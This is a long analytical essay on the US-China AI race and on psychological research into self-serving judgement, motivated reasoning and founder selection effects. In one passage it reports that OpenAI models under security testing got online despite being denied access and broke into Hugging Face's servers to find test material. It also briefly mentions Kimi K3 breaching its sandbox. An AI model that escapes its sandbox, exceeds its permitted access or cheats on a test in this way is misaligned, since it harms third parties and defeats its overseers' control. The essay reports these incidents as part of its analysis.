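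Beijing also restricts exports where it has the advantage. By May 2025 it had retaliated against the American chip controls with bans on exporting critical minerals and rare earths, metals needed to make electric cars and many other products, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Because these bans were retaliatory and cover materials rather than AI, they do not contradict Xi's call for open source. But Qing objects to the American controls partly because they split the global AI supply chain, and Beijing has shown that it too will cut off other countries' supplies.

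Chinese commentators also claim that their side is safer. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) on *Qiushi*'s website, describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. While testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws, OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards but denied the models direct internet access. The models got online anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compares them to a pupil who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. The commentary treats the attack as proof that Washington leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety.

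One incident at one company cannot prove that, any more than DeepSeek's failures on a jailbreak test prove that China would lose control of a superintelligence. Chinese developers have had trouble too. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) discusses concerns that include Moonshot's Kimi K3 breaching its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. The Hugging Face attack is also publicly known partly because OpenAI disclosed it. If Chinese laboratories publish less, as Anthropic's count suggests, a shorter list of Chinese incidents may be due as much to less disclosure as to greater care.

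Both sides cite the release of model weights as evidence, but for opposite conclusions. Anthropic treats it as a danger. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), praises Chinese companies for letting firms, universities and research institutes download their best models without a licence fee. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers also argue that open weights let cybersecurity teams inspect a model and adapt it for defence. Both arguments can be right, because the same download helps defenders and attackers. Some American developers, including Meta, release weights too.

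### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

The American case would be weaker if China were not trying to build AGI, and Chinese planning documents give some evidence that it is not. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. Officials want to spread AI through many industries, boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only cautiously, saying that the country will "explore" development paths for it. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led project to build AGI would probably need.

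Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. Graham Webster of Stanford University sees little sign in China of the American "heroic narrative" in which one laboratory leads humanity into a new era. Funding levels are consistent with these views. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised around $2 billion, including the proceeds of its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

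Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this judgement in support of their own. The Transformer article draws largely on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two should not count as independent sources. Both also emphasise that American companies use the China story in lobbying, which is a reason to check the companies' claims but not evidence about what Beijing wants.

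Public plans are limited evidence too, because a government that wanted superintelligence in order to dominate others would have good reason not to say so. Talk of a race also comes from China. In 2017 Beijing set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Zhou writes that the major countries all see AI as a way to seize the commanding heights of future development and are competing fiercely for it. In the same essay, Zhou lists tests on which Chinese models beat American ones and writes that the gap keeps narrowing.

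Chinese companies' ambitions go beyond the government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that laboratory leaders in China now speak openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, these companies seem to have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

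Qing's essay appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. In it, Qing attacks export controls and warns that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, Qing writes, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds two cautions. Readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

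*Qiushi*'s website (求是网) repeated the whole passage eleven days later in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). Other official publications had raised related concerns earlier. Thorbecke reports that China's latest AI safety framework contains a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) argued that it was better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible disaster.

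The essay is evidence against the view that Chinese officials think of AI only as a useful technology like electricity. It is weaker evidence that they are racing, because Qing describes an intelligence explosion as a danger that no country can manage alone. If the passage reflects what Chinese leaders believe, it also weakens the American claim that the Party would ignore such risks. But Qing does not call for a slowdown, and people can fear a technology and still hurry to build it, as the founders of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have done.

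Not all American officials talk about superintelligence. David Sacks, who shaped Trump's AI policy, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. By Sacks's definition, the two governments want fairly similar things, namely customers, influence over standards and a stronger economy. The countries differ most in their companies. American companies have spent far more than Chinese ones on building AGI and have done far more to persuade their government that a rival must not build it first.

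The two governments have also begun to talk about the danger. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting gives little more detail.

### Objections to the American case

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks what it would mean for China to "lead", since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, or puts AI to use faster. He thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if Chinese systems could attack American infrastructure and American systems could neither stop the attacks nor repair the damage. Such an advantage would have to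 work outside a laboratory test, defeat countermeasures and last beyond a competitor's next release. He argues that Amodei asserts a Chinese lead would bring this kind of advantage without showing how.

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, doubt that any lead would last. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept the method secret, but competitors knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched the model four months later.

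Anthropic answers that chips are harder to copy than ideas. Its paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Arbel and Tokson partly agree, noting that the companies that make the most advanced chip-printing machines have kept their lead for decades. They also accept that self-improving AI could widen an early lead, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Which side is right depends on whether computing power or ideas will limit progress.

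However, Anthropic's own account complicates its position. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier by smuggling chips, renting data centres abroad and training on the outputs of American models. A lasting American lead would depend on stopping all three, which Washington has so far failed to do.

Another objection is that Anthropic's best argument could also apply to the United States. If AI frees rulers from depending on police officers and soldiers, it could free an American president as well. Rendall and colleagues raise this possibility, and Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, doubt that a state that won the race could remain stable internally. Elections, courts and a free press give Americans protections that Chinese citizens lack, which is a serious reason to prefer an American victory, but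 AI might weaken those protections when people needed them most.

Anthropic names the ability to keep a political system stable as one of four fronts in the competition, but doesn't pursue the subject. Its own dispute with the Pentagon, which has designated the company a supply-chain risk, shows why the subject matters. Zhou takes the designation as a sign of deep conflict in Washington over who controls AI. An optimist could say that an American company can still defy its government in public, though a pessimist could answer that the government has begun to punish companies that do.

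Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI might escape human control while assuming, when he discusses China, that it will remain an obedient weapon. This charge is only partly fair, because Amodei treats these as alternatives in which Chinese projects either lose control of their AI or keep control and use it against democracies. The same alternatives apply to an American winner. The political values of the country that builds superintelligence matter a great deal if people can control it, but will make little difference if nobody can. If an American project keeps control, which Americans give the orders also matters a great deal.

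Critics also point to American conduct. Trump rescinded the safety-reporting rules that President Biden had imposed on AI companies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". None of the Chinese texts discussed here is as explicit about trading safety for speed, although Chinese generals may say similar things in private. Zhou cites foreign reports that the American military used generative AI to select targets in Iran. Defenders of the American case can reply that Americans, unlike Chinese citizens, can vote out their leaders, and that American misconduct does not make a Chinese victory any safer. Both replies are sound, but they justify a smaller value gap than Anthropic's scenarios imply.

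Pursuing a decisive lead could also cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard and The Cairo Review both warn that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, before the advantage became permanent. Amodei worried in 2017 that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Anthropic now expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression and improve the chances of cooperation on safety. That depends on how Chinese leaders react to the prospect of losing, and there is little evidence about that. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, urges governments to take Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously without using them as an excuse to escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

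Amodei and Zhong both make the mistake of comparing the rival's record with their own side's intentions, and each concludes that his own side is safer. Amodei judges Chinese companies by the risks they run and American companies by the care they intend to take. Zhong judges the United States by its worst incident and China by the principles in Xi's speech.

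## Experiments on how people judge their own side

Amodei and Zhong each had a side before they compared the two countries, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether loyalty shaped their conclusions or they had good reasons for their loyalty. Psychologists can separate these explanations by assigning people a side at random and then asking for their judgement. The experiments have mostly used American students, often in mock lawsuits. None tested AI developers, whose judgement may be better or worse than a student's.

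### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Motivated reasoning means gathering and weighing evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants to reach. The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out an influential account of it in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). In her account, people who mainly want to be right think harder and use whatever methods seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer use the methods most likely to produce it.

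In Kunda's account, people cannot simply decide to believe what pleases them. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they search their memories for facts and rules to support it. Each fact may be true, but they don't notice that with a different wish they would have recalled different facts and perhaps justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier researchers.

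People's wishes affect which evidence they look for. Kunda and two colleagues led some students to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. When asked to recall their own behaviour, the students who had learned to value introversion recalled more introverted episodes, and did so faster. People's wishes also affect how hard they question what they find. In another of Kunda's experiments, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article linking caffeine to a disease in women. Men, whom the article did not threaten, showed no such difference.

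A wish can also influence when people stop searching. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski argued that people "freeze" their thinking once they reach a conclusion they like, whereas people who fear making a mistake keep considering alternatives. Kunda accepts that this happens but thinks a wish can also make people search longer, or apply different rules from the start.

Evidence limits how far motivated reasoning can shift a belief. Extraverts who learned that introversion was better then rated themselves as less extraverted, but still as more extraverted than introverts rated themselves. Students whom researchers persuaded to endorse a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it but remained opposed. Motivated reasoning would therefore shift a company leader's estimate of the value gap more easily than it would keep the leader from seeing that a rival was obviously superior. But because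 there is little firm evidence about the gap, little prevents a leader who wants it to be large from believing that it is.

The free-speech experiment belongs to research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs. Kunda reports that people change their attitudes in such experiments only when they have freely chosen to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, which threatens their view of themselves as decent and sensible. Someone who chooses to build a technology they call dangerous is in a similar position and may find relief in the thought that a rival would build it more recklessly, though this is a conjecture about AI developers. People can also live with the discomfort and act on self-interest without changing their beliefs to suit it. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, retells a journalist's account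 of a senior employee at an AI start-up who saw a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. Asked why he still helped to build it, he mentioned his nice house and car.

### One lawsuit, two sides

The best-known experiments on self-serving judgement use a road accident in Texas. A motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000, and the evidence about who was at fault is unclear. In 1993 George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and two colleagues gave 160 students the same case file and randomly assigned each to be the plaintiff or the defendant. The students then predicted what a judge had awarded and said what settlement would be fair. Plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did and named a fair settlement $17,709 higher, although the actual award was only $30,560. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky,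 2019) gives these figures. Plaintiff-defendant pairs whose estimates were further apart took longer to settle and more often failed to settle.

This did not prove that the bias caused the failures, since some people may be both stubborn negotiators and poor judges. So in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer varied when people learned their side. Some students learned it before reading the file, and others only after they had read it, predicted the award and judged what was fair.

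*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes by the economist David Autor (2006), describes the rules of the experiment. Both students in a pair received the same 27 pages and knew this. They had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, with $10,000 worth one real dollar. Anyone who predicted the award to within $5,000 earned an extra dollar, which gave students a reason to guess honestly. Pairs failed to settle 28% of the time when they knew their sides before reading, and 6% of the time when they learned them afterwards.

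Both groups had the same money at stake when they negotiated, but only the first group knew its side while reading the evidence. This supports the hypothesis that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already formed. People who compare their own AI company with its rivals are usually like the first group, because they know their side before they read the evidence.

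Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, partly because the failures to settle came from students who gave too much weight to their own side's arguments. The original study seems to have overstated how much settlement depends on when people learn their roles.

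There is stronger evidence that assigning people a side at random changes their predictions. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes a classroom exercise with 391 students at two leading American law schools. The students worked in groups of three on a real insider-trading case before an imaginary Supreme Court, with one arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one acting as a judge. They then predicted who would win. Half of the students who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the judges. In most of the classes, students had learned their roles no more than about 40 minutes earlier. Students in one class who had known their roles for five days were no more biased.

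Spamann assigned the roles at random, so the two groups of advocates should have differed only in their roles, and at least one group must have been wrong on average. The experiment cannot show that both were, since perhaps only the government's advocates overrated the government's chances, or only the defendant's advocates underrated them. Spamann points out that the gap of 30 percentage points is consistent with 70% of the students judging without any bias.

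Spamann also avoids the term "motivated reasoning". The students' predictions stayed biased after the argument was over, when they had nothing left to win. Preparing one side's case may leave its arguments clearer in the mind, even without any wish to believe them. Such a belief could still be self-serving, since it would favour its holder and go beyond the evidence, but appeals to the holder's honesty would do little to correct it.

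Practising lawyers make similar errors, though the causes are harder to separate. In about 2,000 civil trials in California, 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had turned down a settlement better than the verdict they received, according to research that Stark and Milyavsky summarise. More experienced lawyers did no better. These figures do not measure bias directly, because even an unbiased lawyer will sometimes refuse an offer and regret it. Lawyers also choose many of their clients, and may choose those whose cases they already believe in.

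### Morally better and less biased

A laboratory that considers itself the safest winner is making a claim about its character as well as its skill. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked 308 people online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, from 1 to 7, and based their main analysis on 270 of them. On average, people rated themselves 6.10 for trustworthiness and the average person 4.30. For honesty, the scores were 5.93 and 4.44. But they rated themselves as less sociable than average.

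Some of this difference is reasonable. People know themselves better than they know strangers, and a cautious person who knows little about strangers will rate them near the middle of the scale. To separate the reasonable part from the rest, Tappin and McKay measured how closely each participant's self-ratings matched the group's average self-ratings. Someone whose self-ratings closely match the average has good grounds for expecting others to resemble her. The match was closest for moral traits, with an average coefficient of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for traits such as competence and 0.52 for traits such as warmth.

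Most participants described themselves in similar terms, as highly moral, and thought other people were much less so. Tappin and McKay concluded that virtually everyone irrationally inflated their own moral qualities, more than they inflated their competence or sociability. Because the method relies on self-reports, the gap between how people rated themselves and others could also mean that they underrated others. In a race between companies, either error would make the difference in values between one's own company and its rivals look larger than it is.

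In one of the experiments that Kunda reviews, people were more likely to rate themselves above average on traits with several possible meanings, and the tendency shrank when researchers gave them a specific definition. "Responsible" is such a trait. Anthropic can define it by safety research and restricted release, OpenAI or Meta can define it by wide access, and each can then honestly rate itself highly. A shared standard such as the risk of extinction is more specific, but nobody can measure that risk well enough to settle which company does best.

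*Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* reviews conflicting results on whether feeling virtuous makes people behave better. In one set of experiments, feelings of moral superiority were unrelated to how trustworthy people were in a game played for money. In another, criticising someone else made people feel superior, and they then behaved more morally. A company's confidence in its own goodness is therefore weak evidence of how well or badly it will behave.

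People are also poor at noticing their own bias. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. Participants who had rated themselves better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after reading how the better-than-average effect might have influenced them. In the last study, participants explained their test results in ways that flattered them. They considered a peer's similar explanation biased but their own objective.

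Pronin (2007) traces the bias blind spot to two habits. People look for bias in their own thoughts and find none, because bias mostly works outside awareness. They also assume that they see things as they are, and conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. The private emails of OpenAI's founders show that their fear of Google was sincere, but this does not rule out motivated reasoning, which also produces sincere beliefs.

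### Groups that see each other the same way

Loyalty to a group can have similar effects to a role in a lawsuit. In 1951 Princeton and Dartmouth played an unusually rough game of football, and each college blamed the other. Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed students from both a film of the game and asked them to count the infractions. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) cites the result as a classic case of self-serving judgement, since each team's opponents counted more infractions by it than its supporters did. In the original 1954 paper, however, the two groups differed mainly over Dartmouth's team. Princeton students counted an average of 9.8 infractions by that team, and Dartmouth students counted 4.3. For Princeton's team the averages were 4.2 and 4.4. One side can account for most of a disagreement, and these figures do not show whether the Princeton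 students counted too many infractions or the Dartmouth students too few.

Groups also choose the comparisons that suit them. Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were fair to compare salaries with. The two sides' lists differed in self-serving ways, and Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, cite the study as part of their evidence that such judgements cause negotiations to fail. The study was not an experiment, and Autor points out to his students that a union official may name a well-paid district as a bargaining tactic without believing the comparison is fair. AI companies can likewise choose the measures they use to compare themselves with rivals, and outsiders have the same difficulty telling tactics from belief.

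The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner travelled in the Soviet Union, talked to people in Russian and described his impressions in *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961). Soviet citizens described the United States much as Americans described the Soviet Union. They said that American leaders were aggressive and deceived their people, that most Americans did not really support their government, and that nobody could trust the United States to keep its word. Bronfenbrenner was reporting conversations, not the results of a controlled study, and people in a police state may have been careful about what they told a foreigner. Similar images can also be unequally accurate. The Soviet Union did imprison its critics, so the accusation of tyranny was more accurate when Americans made it.

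Distrust of a proposal's source can change how people judge it. Ifat Maoz and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a peace plan that the Israeli government had written. Participants who believed that Palestinians had written it rated it less favourably than those who knew it was Israeli. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, meaning that people value an offer less because an opponent makes it. If it applied to AI, a proposal for joint inspections would look worse to Washington when it came from Beijing, and vice versa. That would make it harder for the two governments to agree on terms that suit them both.

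In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described a spiral of mistrust that can develop between countries even when neither wants a war. It begins when one country arms because it is afraid. Its leaders know that they mean no harm and assume that this is obvious to everyone, but their neighbours can see only the weapons, so they arm as well. The first country's leaders believe the neighbours have nothing to fear from them, so they conclude that the new weapons must be for an attack. They arm further, and each side now has real evidence that the other is dangerous.

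An experiment on police interrogation shows the same process on a small scale, between two people. Autor describes how Saul Kassin and colleagues (2003) had some participants steal $100 in a staged theft and others do nothing. Further participants then questioned them, after being told either that 80% of suspects were guilty or that only 20% were. Questioners who expected guilt were more likely to judge their suspects guilty. People who listened to recordings also thought these questioners' suspects sounded more defensive. The listeners judged 40% of them guilty, against 30% of the other suspects, a difference that could be due to chance. The questioners said they had pressed hardest on the suspects who were in fact innocent.

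Jervis thought that only some rivalries are spirals. When a rival is aggressive, as Nazi Germany was in the 1930s, concessions invite further demands and firmness is safer. The two situations look alike to the countries involved, and a policy that suits one can be disastrous in the other. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and its critics over China is about which situation the US and China are in. Anthropic expects a large American lead to deter Beijing, while the critics expect it to frighten Beijing into more dangerous behaviour.

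Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a meeting at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The White House had just published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is racing to achieve global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. An American official could read the same declaration as a promise to protect the country. One person's secondhand remark doesn't show that the plan changed Chinese policy, but it suggests how a statement meant to rally one country can weaken the advocates of caution in the other.

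Claims about a rival can also start such a process, and they may be better evidence about the speaker than about the rival. In 2017, according to Transformer, Altman sought billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI and warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2015, Altman had suggested a Manhattan Project for AI to Musk.

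### When disagreement is not bias

Two people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence without either reasoning badly. Suppose a report describes a security failure at a laboratory, and such a failure is twice as likely at a careless laboratory as at a careful one. Someone who had put the chance that the laboratory was careless at 20% should raise it to 33%, and someone who had put it at 80% should raise it to 89%. Both have updated correctly, but they are still 56 points apart. If one works at the laboratory and the other at a competitor, an observer could easily mistake this gap for self-serving bias.

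In the 1970s, some psychologists argued that every apparent case of wishful thinking could be the result of ordinary reasoning from earlier beliefs. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand renewed this objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Researchers often show Democrats and Republicans the same information, find that each group prefers what suits its party, and infer that loyalty distorts their reasoning. But the groups also start with different beliefs about the facts and about whom to trust. Information that suits a person's party usually fits what that person already thought, so these experiments can't easily separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of earlier beliefs.

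The objection is strong against several of the group studies. Princeton and Dartmouth students had read different accounts of the game in their college newspapers before they saw the film. An Israeli may reasonably suspect that a plan by Palestinian negotiators contains a hidden disadvantage, because its writers wanted the best terms for themselves. Similarly, an American official who discounts a Chinese safety pledge may be relying on a long record of broken promises, or on an unfair picture of that record.

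The objection that people are only reasoning from their earlier beliefs is much weaker against the experiments with lawsuits. Babcock and Spamann's students were assigned their roles at random, so they did not bring different beliefs to them. These experiments show that taking a side changes judgement, but not that a wish causes the change. Kunda's reply to the older critics rests instead on dissonance experiments, in which people change their attitudes only when they feel a kind of arousal that they cannot attribute to something else. Reasoning from earlier beliefs would not require that arousal.

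The objection also leaves open where the earlier beliefs came from. A researcher who thinks a competitor is careless may have formed that view over years of reading about it as a competitor. If so, the researcher could respond reasonably to new evidence and still reach a biased conclusion. An observer who knows only what AI companies believe now cannot tell whether bias or a reasonable response to evidence produced those beliefs. Comparing them with the beliefs of people outside the race helps to show whether taking part affects what people believe.

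### What reduces the bias

Telling people about the bias does very little. Babcock and Loewenstein warned disputants in an earlier version of the accident experiment, and the warning changed neither their estimates nor how often they settled. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Spamann reminded a random half of the students in the last two classes that they were now giving a neutral opinion. The gap between the advocates was 26 points among those who saw the reminder and 31 among classmates and earlier students who learned their roles in class but did not see it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

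Offering people money for accuracy or giving them more information has not worked much better. Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner offered students €100 for accurately predicting the verdict in a mock criminal case, but the predictions of prosecutors and defenders remained just as far apart. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that giving negotiators more background on a dispute made their judgements of fairness more one-sided, because each side had more facts to choose from.

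Writing down the weaknesses of one's own case did help. Babcock and colleagues gave the accident file to 49 pairs of business students and asked each member of 23 pairs to list the weaknesses of their own side before predicting the award. Of those pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and their legal costs were half as high. The exercise makes people consider evidence they would otherwise pass over, which is the step where Kunda argues that reasoning goes wrong.

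Stark and Milyavsky ran a similar exercise with 468 students from 12 American law schools. They raised the sums in the file by half to allow for inflation, so the award became $45,840. They also made the fairness question more personal by asking students what they themselves considered fair. The table shows how much higher the plaintiff side's answers were, on average, than the defendant side's.

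| Experiment | Listed weaknesses? | Gap in predicted award | Gap in fair settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) | No | $14,527 | $17,709 |
| Babcock and colleagues | No | $21,783 | Not reported |
| Babcock and colleagues | Yes | $4,676 | Not reported |
| Stark and Milyavsky | No | $8,172 | $16,351 |
| Stark and Milyavsky | Yes | −$3,065 | $15,684 |

In the 2019 experiment, the exercise removed the gap in predictions but barely changed the gap in judgements of fairness. The gap in predictions was small to begin with and could have been due to chance. Students who strongly disliked ambiguity were more biased than others, but the exercise worked about as well for them.

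Claims about the AI race also differ in whether they concern prediction or fairness. "A catastrophe is less likely if we win" is a prediction, while "Our values should shape the technology" is closer to a judgement of fairness. The students' results suggest that if an AI company made its leaders list reasons why a rival might be the safer winner, their estimate of the value gap could improve, but they would probably remain just as sure that they deserved to win. The comparison is loose, because the students were predicting an award that someone had already made, and nobody can look up the true value gap.

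Other methods work before people reach a conclusion. Kunda cites experiments in which people reasoned more carefully because they expected to justify their judgements to others, but only when they knew this before seeing the evidence. An AI company would therefore gain more by telling its staff in advance that outsiders will question their estimates than by asking them to defend a conclusion afterwards. Spamann mentions a 2018 test in which Mark Schweizer asked people for the separate probabilities that go into a calculation, then showed them the result, and the bias disappeared. For the race, the separate estimates would include each side's chance of winning, the risk if each side won and the risk that racing adds. A leader could still skew every estimate, but other people could question the figures.

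All these successes were with students or other people who had little to lose. When researchers asked practising lawyers to list the weaknesses of cases they were working on, the lawyers' predictions did not improve. The researchers suggested that lawyers with more invested in the outcome may be harder to correct. The leaders of AI companies have far more invested in the AI race than a lawyer has in one case.

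## How founding, hiring and money favour confident competitors

Even if nobody in the AI race had any of these biases, the people running the companies would probably still overrate their own side on average, because someone who thinks their own victory would do harm has little reason to found a company. This is a selection effect, a pattern that arises because only some kinds of people enter the sample. Some founders have judged themselves correctly and others have made an honest mistake in their own favour, while the people who made the opposite mistake have gone to work on something else.

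### Honest founders who overestimate

Suppose many possible founders each estimate the value gap between their own company and a rival. The true gap is zero for all of them, so it makes no difference who wins, but none of them knows this. Each estimate has a random error drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the truth, and overestimates are as common as underestimates.

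If only candidates with a positive estimate start a company, half of them do, and their average estimate is √(2/π), or about 0.8. The errors cancel out across all candidates but not among the founders, because the people with offsetting errors didn't start companies. If one unit stands for 10 percentage points of catastrophe risk, the founders believe on average that their own victory would make a catastrophe 8 points less likely.

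Selection can also be stricter. If five people consider the project and only the most optimistic goes ahead, that person's estimate averages about 1.16, or 11.6 points of risk. In the earlier example, a company that could raise its chance of winning from 40% to 50% had reason to race if the gap was more than 10 points. This founder would therefore race, adding a full point to everyone's risk.

The assumption that no company is better than another is extreme. If the true gaps instead vary as much as the errors do, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the founders who enter have an average estimate of 1.13 and an average true gap of 0.56. On average, they are better winners than their rivals, but by only half as much as they think.

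Companies also differ in how they plan to make AI go well, and founders tend to choose plans they overrate. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, the economist Van den Steen (2004) models rational people who start from different beliefs and choose the action that seems most likely to succeed. They are more likely to choose an action whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated. As a result, a disproportionate number expect to outperform others, and they credit their successes to their own choice while blaming failures on outside causes. An AI founder who overrates safety research will tend to build a company around it, one who overrates wide access will tend to build a company around that, and each will think the other chose the worse plan.

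### The unilateralist's curse

The same arithmetic applies to whether anyone should build a dangerous technology at all. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone, but their estimates of the step's value contain random errors. If each acts on their own judgement, the step happens whenever the most optimistic member thinks it worthwhile, even if all the others think it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

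The idea of the unilateralist's curse was adapted from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the same point, that everyone else in the auction thought the item was worth less than the winner paid.

If *N* people can take a step with true value *V*, and *F* is the cumulative distribution of their errors, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. The table shows how this chance grows with *N* for a harmful step with a true value of −1, and how much the most optimistic person overestimates a step whose true value is zero. The errors are independent and again have a standard deviation of 1.

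| People able to act | Chance that someone takes a step worth −1 | Average highest estimate of a step worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 97% | 1.87 |

Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the race to build the atomic bomb. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

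The curse does not fit the AI race exactly, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value regardless of who takes it, whereas AI companies claim that it matters a great deal who wins. So the curse applies best to decisions with similar effects whoever makes them, such as founding one more competitor or releasing a model that prompts everyone else to hurry. OpenAI's founders thought someone would build the technology anyway. If they were right, one more laboratory might do little harm, but other founders could reason the same way and together create the race that each expected.

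Someone who understands the curse can correct for it without talking to anyone. Suppose again that true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that a founder's evidence suggests a value of 1. On average, half of a high estimate is luck, so the founder should estimate the value at 0.5. If four other people have equally good evidence and all of it is negative, the best estimate falls to about −0.5, and the founder should stay out. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a group of four, each person should act only if their evidence puts the value above 1.

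Sharing information helps more. If five people averaged their estimates, the typical error would fall from 1 to about 0.45. If their average for a worthless project were positive, it would typically be about 0.36 too high, compared with 0.8 for one person judging alone. But rival companies keep much of their evidence secret, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that people often disagree even after full discussion.

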